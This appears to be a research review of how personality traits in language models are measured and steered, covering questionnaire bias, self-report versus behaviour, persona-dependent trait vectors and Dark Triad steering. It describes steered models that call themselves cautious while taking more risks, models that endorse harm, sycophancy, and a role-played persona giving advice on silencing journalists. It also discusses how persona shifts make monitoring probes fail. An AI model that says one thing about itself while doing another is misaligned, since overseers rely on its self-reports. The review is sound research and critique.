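Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed with items describing neuroticism tended to disagree with items describing its opposite (a correlation of −0.82), but models that agreed with one set tended to agree with the other (0.68). A bias towards giving similar answers whichever way the items were worded therefore accounted for 84 per cent of the differences between models on neuroticism, compared with 9 per cent of those between people. Across the five traits,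 it accounted for 81 to 90 per cent in models and 9 to 16 per cent in people. Five models gave the same number for every item. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but still didn't show the human pattern.

These percentages describe differences between models, not the level of a trait. If all 56 models were equally agreeable, bias would account for 100 per cent of the differences in their scores, however agreeable they were. But Meyer and colleagues also found that, with the bias separated out, most models scored near the midpoint of each trait.

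Stable questionnaire scores don't show that behaviour moves with them, because a consistent tendency to choose high numbers could produce some of that stability. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated questionnaires contain reliable information about which model answered, though less so across languages. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports fairly stable personality profiles, but leaves checks against behaviour for later work.

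Behavioural tasks have a version of this problem. If option B is always the risky one, a model biased towards the letter B will appear risk-seeking. Across 29 questionnaire scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that models answered less consistently when the items were more balanced. The correlation was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

Steering experiments compare a model with itself, so a bias in how it rates items cancels out unless the vector changes that bias. Suppose a vector raises every rating on the 50-item questionnaire by one point. The extraversion score stays the same because it has equal numbers of positively scored and reverse-scored items. The neuroticism score lacks this balance and rises by 0.6 points, so the vector would look like a neuroticism vector. Vectors made from "Yes" and "No" replies carry an obvious risk of this.

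### Items whose purpose is obvious

A model can also recognise what an item measures and answer accordingly. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaires with a measure whose purpose is hidden. The study calculated how likely eight open models were to write each of five ready-made replies to realistic user questions. Human raters had already rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking, and a reply counted as agreeable if agreeable people tended to identify with it.

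The researchers then ranked the Big Five traits within each model. Rankings from a 44-item and a 10-item questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.77. The ranking from reply probabilities correlated at only 0.26 with the longer questionnaire and 0.11 with the shorter one. The correlation with the longer one varied widely across models, from −0.50 to 0.90, partly because a ranking of five traits contains little information.

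When asked whether an item measured a given trait, models had average F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.83 on the questionnaires (1 is perfect). They scored 0.09 on the realistic replies, which included some for human values. Song and colleagues then disguised the questionnaire items, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait categories then explained 24 per cent of the variation in the ratings, down from 49 per cent. Obvious wording therefore seems to produce much of the consistency, although some of the new items may be worse measures of their traits.

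The probability measure could hide a real preference, because a reply's probability depends on its length and phrasing as well as the trait it expresses. Song and colleagues got a similar gap after adjusting for length, but phrasing is harder to adjust for. A steering experiment could avoid most of this problem by comparing the probability of the same reply before and after adding the vector.

### Self-reports and behaviour in unsteered models

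Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models. Ten were open models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, and the others were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models completed questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then tasks that measured five kinds of behaviour:

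- **Risk-taking:** how many of 32 cards to turn over, when each good card earns points and a bad one brings a large loss.
- **Stereotyping:** how strongly the model pairs names from different social groups with good or bad words.
- **Epistemic honesty:** how well its confidence matches its accuracy on factual questions.
- **Self-reflective honesty:** whether it keeps the same confidence when it reviews an answer.
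- **Sycophancy:** whether it changes its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees.

About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models did somewhat better. Among all links, significant or not, 68 per cent had the expected direction in GPT-4o and 82 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, the only model that clearly beat chance.

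This part of the experiment was unlikely to find much. Within each model, Han and colleagues compared runs that differed only in a general system prompt, the temperature (the amount of randomness in the output) and random variation. Those changes may hardly affect a trait, in which case there would be little reason to expect behaviour to change.

Their second experiment is more informative because it changed the trait deliberately. A prompt describing an agreeable persona greatly raised self-reported agreeableness. When the researchers tested how well each score predicted whether the persona was present, the coefficients were 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness but only −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy, depending on the style of prompt. A persona with strong self-regulation also changed the questionnaire scores but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

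Taubenfeld and colleagues made the questionnaire and the behaviour test easier to compare. They reworded questionnaire items on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as rules for giving advice, such as recommending that an upset person try to see the other side. They used 155 of these rules to produce 2,262 scenarios, each with one action that followed the rule and one that broke it. Three people checked every scenario. Then 25 models rated the rules and advised users in the scenarios.

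Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. All 25 models also rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This second result is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because the comparison used only scenarios that divided human raters, and there is no reason to equate the midpoint of a rating scale with choosing the impulsive action in half of them. Comparing the models' rankings avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where either scale has its midpoint.

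### When self-report does predict behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *The Personality Illusion*, argues that the earlier paper used the wrong kind of questionnaire. In people, a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while a stated intention to perform that behaviour correlates with it at about 0.47. The later paper therefore compares Big Five items with items based on the theory of planned behaviour, which concern one action in one setting, such as "I intend to follow a gain-seeking strategy" in the card game.

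They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, using every combination of three choices:

- Big Five items or behaviour-specific items
- the questionnaire and task in the same conversation or in separate ones
- runs that varied only in general settings, or runs with 30 different personas

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the best Big Five trait for each of the first three tasks correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant, fewer than expected by chance. The behaviour-specific items correlated much more strongly with behaviour. The first three columns of numbers below are correlations between self-report and behaviour. The last shows how similar a model's behaviour was with and without the questionnaire in the same conversation.

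| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | 0.98 |

Same-conversation figures need careful interpretation because the questionnaire can change the behaviour it is supposed to predict, as it did for sycophancy. Half of the questionnaires described one policy and half described its opposite, and a model that has just read about a policy tends to adopt it. The correlation disappeared when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation.

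Honesty provides the strongest evidence for self-report, because most of its correlation survived the separation. The correlation for implicit bias was also stable, but it was negative, so models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues count this as consistent with theory, since people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. An auditor who relied on the self-reports would still wrongly expect these models to be less biased.

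Self-report can predict behaviour when the questionnaire items describe that behaviour and the behaviour is stable from one conversation to the next, but this also depends on the model. Pooled over tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a positive correlation between self-report and behaviour across separate conversations. Personas made self-reports more stable but did not restore the correlation in any other model.

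Both studies analysed the tasks separately, which may not be a fair test of the Big Five. A broad trait should show more clearly in an average over many behaviours than in one card game.

### Separate directions for self-report and behaviour

Prompting experiments can't show whether self-report and behaviour diverge inside the model, because a questionnaire and a game already put it in different states. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding the same vector in both situations. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from Alibaba, Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and Mistral.

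They measured risk-taking with the card game and a second game, in which each pump of a balloon earns money until the balloon bursts. For self-report, they used the 44-item Big Five questionnaire and DOSPERT, a questionnaire about willingness to take risks. They scored the Big Five answers using a profile that research associates with risk-taking: high openness and extraversion, and low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism.

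The table sorts nine extraction methods into four groups and gives each group's median effect. Effects are measured in standard deviations, calculated from the effects of random vectors added at the same strength. The researchers counted an effect as real only if it was above 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task, such as "Take maximum risks" | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
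| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions matching the risk profile | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from the two kinds of personal description passed the threshold in 31 of 40 self-report tests but in none of 40 behavioural tests. Making them up to eight times as strong didn't change this. A researcher who used only a questionnaire would have concluded that these directions make a model take risks.

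One of the directions made from the model's own choices changed the log-odds of turning over more than half the cards by 1.77, equivalent to going from 29 to 71 per cent. But these directions probably don't represent a general appetite for risk either, because they kept only 7 per cent of their effect on the other game. The researchers made them by contrasting boards on which the model chose many cards with boards on which it chose few, so the directions may represent how favourable a board looks, and steering may change the model's estimate of the odds.

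The task-instruction vectors seemed to change both self-report and behaviour, so Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested whether wording explained the effect. They made 12 directions for surface features, such as large quantities, response formats and agreement with questionnaire items, and removed them from each steering vector. The task-instruction vectors kept only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour, which no longer passed the threshold at any strength. Much of the original effect had come from cues to choose a large number. The own-choice vectors kept 74 per cent, and the self-report effects of the other three groups fell to about 65 per cent of their original size.

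Directions that changed behaviour were nearly orthogonal to those that changed self-report, while directions that changed the same kind of output overlapped. The overlap matters because near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence of separation. A second projection test also supports the separation. Removing all the self-report components from the behavioural vectors left 92 to 97 per cent of their effect on behaviour, and removing the behavioural components from the task-instruction vectors left their effect on self-report intact.

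The researchers also tried ablation, removing other groups' directions from the model's activations at every layer and token instead of editing the vector before adding it. The own-choice vectors kept only 40 per cent of their effect on behaviour, and the Big Five vectors kept 32 per cent of theirs on self-report. Vectors that start out separate therefore seem to rely on some of the same later processing. Ablating the 12 surface directions almost eliminated steering of self-report, but it also changed the unsteered answers, so it may have damaged the model's ability to give a rating.

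Finally, the researchers combined a vector for behaviour, B, with one for self-report, S:

v = (1 − β)B ± βS

They rescaled the result to a standard length and tried values of β from 0.3 to 0.7. Reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91 per cent of cases with a plus sign, and in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent with a minus sign, depending on the model. With the minus sign, a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks. These figures count only the direction of each change, not its size. The plus sign changed self-report and behaviour separately rather than creating a link between them, which is roughly what adding two independent vectors should do.

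The study covers only risk-taking, which is a difficult trait to test. Questionnaires and games correlate only weakly in people too, and the Big Five profile came from research on people's self-reported risk-taking. The profile's failure to change card choices is therefore weaker evidence against trait directions than it first appears. The models also answered only with single numbers, and in the balloon game they gave about 4 per cent of their probability to the numbers the researchers scored, so those results are weak evidence of what the models would normally write.

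### What would validate a trait direction?

Validation should start with behaviour known to differ between people high and low in the trait. For extraversion, this might be how often a model playing a party guest starts a conversation, or how long it keeps one going. Several such tasks are better than one, since the own-choice vectors would have looked like an excellent risk direction if tested only on the game they came from. The tasks should run in conversations that contain no questionnaire and don't reuse wording from the texts that produced the vector.

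The questionnaire is still useful if it has equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items, because researchers can then report the change in the trait separately from the change in the model's tendency to agree with any item. When free text needs a judge, the judge should record what the model did, such as whether it approached a stranger, before anyone interprets this as extraversion.

Each effect also needs to be compared with the effects of random vectors of the same strength, and with the effect of a vector for surface features such as enthusiasm or large numbers. *Persona Cartography* similarly used its control adapter to separate the effect of a trait from the effects of training.

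The same tasks can test discriminant validity if they include behaviours that belong to other traits. If an extraversion vector makes a model start more conversations but also miss deadlines and give in to every objection, it has changed something broader than extraversion. A vector that changes only questionnaire scores should have a narrower name, such as a direction for extraverted self-description.

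## Is a trait direction the same in every persona and situation?

A trait direction could pass these tests when the model speaks as its default assistant but fail when it plays someone else. Researchers extract most directions in the assistant's voice, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the assistant as only the default persona. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* presents trait vectors as tools for monitoring and controlling a model's character. A failure outside the assistant persona would matter most for monitoring, because a monitor is most useful when the model has stopped behaving like the assistant.

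A persona can make a probe misclassify replies without changing the trait direction. Suppose that in the assistant's voice, assertive replies project to 1 on average and unassertive ones to −1, and the probe's threshold is 0. When the model plays a drill sergeant, the two averages might rise to 4 and 2. The probe would label nearly every reply assertive, even though the direction separates the groups as well as before. Moving the threshold to 3 would fix this. If the persona changes the direction itself, a new threshold isn't enough, and a steering vector made from the assistant's replies will push activations partly in the wrong direction.

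### Extracting the vectors again under other personas

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests this by prompting a model to adopt different personas and extracting the trait vectors again under each one. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended substantially on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how steering changed behaviour and how well probes worked. The researchers conclude that probes and steering vectors may become less reliable as a model moves away from the assistant persona.

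Sampling error could explain part of this pattern, because a poorly estimated vector would differ from the others and steer badly. But the pattern is consistent across traits and personas, so sampling error is less likely to explain all of it.

Even a real difference between vectors doesn't prove that the model represents the trait differently. Suppose one number in the activations stands for assertiveness and another for politeness. If an assertive assistant is polite and an assertive pirate is rude, their mean differences might be (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The cosine between these vectors is only 0.6, although the same number stands for assertiveness in both.

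Researchers who compare a trait vector across personas should also measure how much it changes when only the prompt format changes, because a persona prompt alters the wording of the replies as well as the character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares several formats for eliciting a trait, but does not establish how the vectors would vary across a broader set of prompts.

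They should also check that the model has adopted more than a name and a voice. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play Voldemort. When they set up the character with examples in the prompt, the model introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to say how a leader could silence critical journalists. When they used a system prompt instead, it introduced itself in much the same way but gave the advice. A trait vector extracted from the first Voldemort might closely match the assistant's simply because the model was still behaving like the assistant.

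### The person-situation debate

Psychologists have long argued about whether behaviour depends mainly on the person or on the situation. Gordon Allport held in 1937 that different situations can bring out the same trait in different forms, so an agreeable person might comfort a friend and compromise with a colleague. Walter Mischel challenged the idea of consistent traits in 1968, and later proposed with Yuichi Shoda that people are consistent in how their behaviour varies from one situation to another. Whole Trait Theory, which *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) summarises, treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. The average is stable, but the states vary with goals, cues and other people. *PTCBENCH* (2026) cites evidence that life events and locations also affect how people express their traits.

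The modern view is that behavior depends on the trait, the situation and their interaction. For example, Ana might start six conversations at a party and Ben two, while each starts one at a job interview. Ana is more outgoing on average, and both are more outgoing at the party. The interaction is that the difference between them appears only at the party.

### One feature across many situations

*From Representations to Behaviors* applies this framework to the sparse autoencoder features described earlier. Because the two sentences in each pair shared a situation, features that respond to the situation would mostly cancel out. The pairs covered the six facets of each trait equally. The features still moved the model's choices in the expected direction on TRAIT, which uses a separate set of situations.

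This is evidence that one direction can work across situations on average, but not that it works equally well in each one. Because the score is averaged over all situations, a feature that made the model much more outgoing at work and slightly less outgoing at home would still look successful. The search also kept only features that were active in at least a fifth of the sentences for one pole, so it would have missed most features specific to a few situations.

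Wording also affects how well the features separate high-trait from low-trait sentences. In a further test, the researchers reworded the sentences but kept the situations and reactions the same. The neuroticism feature had been active in 274 more high-trait than low-trait sentences, out of 500 of each, and this gap fell to 151 after the rewording. For openness, it fell from 132 to 95, not far above the cutoff of 80.

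### Choosing neurons to suit the situation

In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) expected different situations to involve different neurons. They sorted the PersonalityBench questions into 30 topics, such as dating, philosophy and fashion, and used Deng and colleagues' method to search for personality neurons in each topic separately. On a plot of the principal components, the most distant topics for a single trait were about as far apart as different traits.

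The plot probably exaggerates the effect of the situation. Neurons that pass the selection threshold count at their full activation rate, and all others count as zero. A neuron whose activity differs between the two poles by 11 percentage points in one topic and 9 in another could therefore count as 0.55 in the first topic and 0 in the second, although its response to the trait has hardly changed. The activation rates also depend on subject matter, so a question about music would look different from one about law even if the same neurons controlled personality in both.

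Their steering method, IRIS (identify, retrieve, steer), works as follows:

1. For each trait and topic, store the neurons that are more active for one pole than the other.
2. For a new question, run the model with a high-trait prompt and a low-trait prompt, and record how the neurons' activity differs.
3. Compare this difference with the stored pattern for each topic, using cosine similarity, and convert the 30 similarities into weights that add up to 1.
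4. Increase each high-pole neuron as Deng and colleagues did, but multiply the increase by the weights of the topics in which the neuron was selected. Switch off the low-pole neurons of any topic whose weight is above 0.10.

PERSONA (Feng et al.) keeps its vectors fixed and changes only their strengths from one reply to the next, while IRIS can also change which neurons it uses.

It is unclear how much the choice of topic contributes. The published formula for the weights is a softmax:

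weight of topic t = e^(similarity of t) / sum of e^(similarity) over all topics

If one topic had a similarity of 1 and the other 29 had a similarity of 0, the best match would get a weight of only 2.72 / (2.72 + 29), or about 0.09. Unless the system rescales the similarities first, the weights will be nearly equal and few topics, if any, will pass the 0.10 threshold. With equal weights, a neuron selected in all 30 topics gets the full increase, while one selected in three topics gets a tenth of it. IRIS may therefore work by favouring neurons that matter in every situation, which is the opposite of its rationale. Testing it with exactly equal weights would show whether it does.

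IRIS improves scores somewhat, averaging 9.59 out of 10 on PersonalityBench in Llama 3 8B, compared with 9.43 for neurons selected without regard to topic. The whole gain comes from openness, which rose from 8.50 to 9.63, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell slightly. The baseline scores are identical to those Deng and colleagues published, so Wei and colleagues probably reused them, and the baseline and IRIS scores may come from different versions of the judge.

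Wei and colleagues' own benchmark, SPBench, gives a better comparison. It has 90 questions per trait, spread over the 30 topics. IRIS scored 9.26 and the ordinary neuron method 9.09, and IRIS was slightly ahead on all five traits. Five human judges also preferred IRIS, ranking it 2.18 on average, against 2.42 for the P² prompt and 2.62 for ordinary neurons.

The steered model's answers still varied by topic. When the researchers steered neuroticism, for example, its answers to questions about history and nostalgia were unusually calm. But SPBench has only about three questions per topic for each trait, so some of the largest differences may be due to chance.

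### Varying personality, role and style together

Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, measured how context changes the effect of a personality prompt. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations with another model and varied three parts of its prompt:

- **Personality:** high in one of the Big Five traits, or no trait specified.
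- **Role:** a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop, or a customer there.
- **Style:** emotional, rational or unspecified.

This gives 54 combinations, each with 20 conversations in English and 20 in Japanese, for a total of 1,080 per language. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the traits from 1 to 5. The table shows the estimated share of the variation in English scores that each factor explains when the prompt specified no style.

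| Trait | Trait instruction | Role | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 25% | 42% | 12% |
| Conscientiousness | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Extraversion | 29% | 25% | 0% |
| Agreeableness | 5% | 8% | 2% |

Role affected openness more than the instruction to be open did. Even with no trait specified, the model sounded more conscientious in a shop and more open in casual chat. As a salesperson, it had a similar overall profile under every personality instruction except high neuroticism. Neuroticism depended almost entirely on the trait instruction, which explained 93 per cent of the variation. Style substantially affected conscientiousness and agreeableness.

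The interactions may come from a ceiling on the scores rather than from differences in how the model represents a trait in each role. If a salesperson already scores 4.8 for conscientiousness, an instruction to be conscientious can add at most 0.2, while a chat partner who starts at 3.5 can rise by as much as 1.5. This would create an interaction even if the instruction moved the activations by the same amount in both roles. Nagao and colleagues tested only high-trait instructions, which makes ceilings more likely. They measured only the text, not the activations, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

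### One direction or a family of directions?

There are two ways to explain how a trait's expression varies with context. One is that the model has a single direction for the trait, and the rest of the context changes how that direction affects the output. The other is that the model has a family of related directions. For persona p, the trait direction would be

vₚ = s + dₚ

Here s is the part all personas share, and dₚ is the part specific to this persona. If there is a single direction, dₚ contains only things that accompany the trait, such as the pirate's rudeness, but if there is a family of directions, dₚ helps produce the trait itself.

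The most detailed evidence is about preferences, which may not work like the Big Five. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B choose between two tasks at a time. They used the choices to estimate a preference score for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. They repeated the measurements with six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross.

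Several results suggest that the personas share a direction. The probe trained on the assistant partly predicted the sadist's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. The two personas' preferences correlated at −0.15, so the probe was not just predicting what the assistant would choose. Steering with the same vector also worked for all six personas. Adding it to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 5 to 95 per cent.

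The effect on free writing depended on the persona. Adding the vector made the sadist sound more evil, raising a judge's score from 3.1 to 4.9, but the assistant's score stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. This is consistent with a single direction for "what I value", where what is valued depends on the character. However, the vector may also have made the model more willing to play the sadist. In a published example, the unsteered model refused the role when asked what makes a meaningful life, while the steered model answered in character.

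Other results suggest that a trait has a family of related directions rather than a single one. When Gilg and colleagues applied one persona's probe to another persona, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and only 0.43 with those of the persona in use. Transfer almost disappeared when they fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B to adopt the sadist persona, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector from a fine-tuned model can recover a trait direction in a related model where the standard method fails, so fine-tuning doesn't always prevent transfer.

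Probes can make similar predictions even when their directions differ, so the low average cosine similarity between the probes for different personas (0.09) isn't strong evidence for separate directions. For example, if an activation has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 9 and 1, probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but their predictions correlate at (9 − 1) / (9 + 1), or 0.8, because both rely mainly on the first number. Gilg and colleagues also found several orthogonal probes that tracked preferences within their original data, and they don't claim to have found a unique direction.

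With the total held at 2,000 tasks, training the probe on four personas instead of one raised its average correlation for a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. The formula above predicts such an improvement. If s and every dₚ have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, two personas' vectors have a cosine of 0.5. The average of four such vectors has a cosine of 0.63 with a fifth, because averaging shrinks the persona-specific parts relative to s. But the improvement would occur whether dₚ was part of the trait or only accompanied it.

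The workshop version of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the preference representation as "largely shared" across personas. The full paper says only that some preference information transfers, which fits the mixed results better.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the same direction can give opposite readings as a model changes roles. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers and applied it to Gemma 3 27B during scripted conversations. After a conversation in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, but it still classified answers to basic science questions correctly. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the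 probe's readings switched back and forth with the role.

Because the probe still worked for basic science, the whole direction can't simply have rotated. The model seems to have changed which answers it placed at the "factual" end, which is closer to a single direction whose content depends on context. But in separate experiments, steering along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. An extraversion monitor could have the same problem if a model plays a character for whom quiet behaviour counts as outgoing.

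Frising and Balcells found that a character description can override steering. This could happen because the character weakens the model's response to a shared direction or because it makes the model use a different one. The persona-specific vectors in the workshop paper are more direct evidence for a family of directions, but researchers still need to test whether the parts that differ between these vectors produce the trait.

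### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could extract a vector for extraversion under several personas, in several situations, using the same questions throughout. They should extract each vector twice, from separate sets of replies, to measure sampling error. Suppose two personas' vectors have a cosine of 0.4, but two estimates for the same persona have a cosine of only 0.5. The cosine corrected for sampling error is then 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which means much of the apparent difference between the personas is noise.

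The main test would be to steer one persona, such as the pirate, with each of these vectors:

- the pirate's own extraversion vector
- the assistant's extraversion vector
- the average vector from all the other personas
- the part of the pirate's vector at right angles to that average
- a random vector

The researchers would test each vector at several strengths, because the pirate might respond to the assistant's vector only at a higher strength. They would count behaviours such as starting a conversation, since a judge might mistake the pirate's loud voice for extraversion. If there is a single direction for extraversion, the average vector should work about as well as the pirate's own, and the part at right angles should change the pirate's manner without making it more outgoing. If there is a family of directions, the part at right angles should make the pirate more outgoing but have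 much less effect on the assistant.

Researchers could use the same data to test how much a monitor must change for each new persona. They could apply the assistant's probe to the pirate's replies unchanged, then adjust only its threshold, and finally train a new probe on those replies. If adjusting the threshold restored the accuracy, a monitor would need only a few labelled replies from each new persona.

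## Do directions for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism produce harmful behaviour?

Monitoring matters most for traits that lead to harming other people, such as narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which psychologists call the Dark Triad. Strengthening these traits in language models, whether by steering or by fine-tuning, has made the models more willing to endorse harm. The traits themselves may not have caused this, because many of the harm tests resemble the questionnaires that researchers used to find or train the traits.

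### The Dark Triad and its questionnaire

Narcissism combines grandiosity with entitlement, psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness, and Machiavellianism is a cynical, calculating readiness to manipulate people. In this research, the terms refer to tendencies that vary across the general population, not to clinical diagnoses.

The usual measure of these traits is the Short Dark Triad (SD3), which has nine statements per trait, each rated from 1 to 5. *Neural fingerprint of the dark triad* gives an example statement for each trait: hiding things from people who don't need to know them (Machiavellianism), having been compared to famous people (narcissism), and wanting payback to be quick and nasty (psychopathy).

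The SD3 doesn't separate the traits well. *Measuring the dark triad* (Knitter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 11 North American studies and concluded that the SD3's items need revision. The main problem is the overlap between Machiavellianism and psychopathy. In theory, Machiavellians are patient and self-controlled while psychopaths are impulsive, but in one study the paper cites, questionnaire measures of the two traits shared nearly 80 per cent of their variance.

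Papers on language models often describe people with dark traits as understanding others' feelings (cognitive empathy) without sharing them (affective empathy). In human studies, this description fits narcissism best and psychopathy worst. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies of 5,328 people and found that affective empathy correlated at −0.35 with psychopathy, −0.29 with Machiavellianism and −0.13 with narcissism. Cognitive empathy had no significant correlation with narcissism (0.06) and a weak negative one with Machiavellianism (−0.09). For psychopathy, *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad*, a literature review, found a negative correlation with cognitive empathy in about 90 per cent of results.

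Alignment researchers use narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism because these traits already have measures of manipulation and callousness, and human results to compare against. Neither exists for a trait that researchers define themselves, such as the "evil" persona vector, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) links to broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning.

### Steering with three dark features

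Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered Llama 3.3 70B with sparse autoencoder features, the learned components of a model's activations. To find the features, they gave the model 140 items from four questionnaires on the dark traits. The model wrote two or three sentences explaining a view of each item, once as a manipulative, entitled character and once as a kind, honest one. They kept the three features most specific to the manipulative character's answers. These features are labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

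For comparison, they searched the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian" and found three different features. They also tried a prompt that told the model it was deeply Machiavellian.

The model then took five tests:

- the SD3
- a 36-item empathy questionnaire
- 12 workplace and everyday scenarios written for the study, covering exploitation, deception, callousness, aggression and grandiosity
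- 20 moral dilemmas
- a game in which it could lie to another player

In half of the dilemmas, harming someone achieves little, so the harm is wrong under almost any moral theory. In the other half, the harm prevents something worse. The table gives averages over five runs. The first three result columns use a scale from 1 to 5, and the last two show how often the model endorsed the harm.

| Condition | Scenarios | SD3 | Callousness | Harm for little benefit | Harm to prevent worse |
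|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 1.77 | 20% | 20% |
| Dark features, strength 0.2 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 2.53 | 18% | 40% |
| Dark features, strength 0.4 | 2.15 | 3.31 | 3.73 | 48% | 50% |
| Dark features, strength −0.4 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 2.10 | 40% | 36% |
| Features chosen by label, 0.4 | 1.33 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 5.00 | 40% | 50% |

At a strength of 0.4, the model's willingness to report a colleague's error for its own advantage rose from 2 to 4, as did its willingness to claim credit for a team's work. Its self-rated cognitive empathy fell only from 3.92 to 3.50, while callousness roughly doubled. Berg and Lulla compare this with the human pattern. But the empathy score is a self-rating, so it doesn't show whether the model can read emotions.

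The score on the scenarios rose by 0.77 points on a five-point scale, compared with 3.45 points for the Machiavellian prompt. The 0.77-point rise is reported as an effect of 10.62 standard deviations. That figure is so large because the standard deviation measures only the variation between repeated runs of one model on the same 12 questions, which was less than 0.1.

The dilemmas are poor evidence that these features control harm. Pushing the features in the opposite direction, which should have made the model kinder, also doubled its endorsement of harm for little benefit. Steering may simply have disturbed its moral judgement. Berg and Lulla didn't steer with random features at the same strength, which would have shown how much disturbance to expect. Several other scores also moved toward the middle of the scale, as they would if the model's answers became less decisive. For example, the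 average psychopathy score on the SD3 rose from 1.65 to exactly 3.00, the midpoint. Callousness, however, went well past the midpoint.

Berg and Lulla also steered with each feature alone. "Acting without consequences" had the broadest effect and was the only one that made the model more likely to retaliate against an insult. "Manipulation and control" affected exploitation but not aggression. They conclude that the features work through separate mechanisms. They also claim that the combined effect is larger than the sum of the individual ones, but it is smaller in their figures. The three features raised the scenario score by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32 separately, a total of 0.85, and by 0.77 together.

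### Could the tests have detected deception?

The study's central finding is that steering increased exploitation without increasing deception. Scores stayed at 1.00 in both deception scenarios, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer. The pattern of lies and truths in the game didn't change either. Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception depend on separate mechanisms, and that safety training may have protected the model against deception in particular.

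The game can't support this conclusion. In each of its six rounds, the model saw what two options would pay each player, then told the other player which option was better. The researchers swapped the two options' payoffs, which made true recommendations false and false ones true, but the model still recommended option B. It was apparently choosing a favourite option instead of deciding whether to lie. Its answers stayed the same even with the Machiavellian prompt, which described the model as manipulating others for personal gain.

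The two deception scenarios are better evidence, because the Machiavellian prompt must have affected them. With that prompt, the 12 items averaged 4.83 out of 5, or 58 out of 60 in total, so these two together scored at least 8 out of 10. Their scores can therefore show a large change, and steering produced none.

But two items are few, and the model answered each with a single digit. If steering had raised the probability of answering 2 from almost zero to 5 per cent, five runs would probably not have shown it. Researchers could check the probabilities of the digits for such a change.

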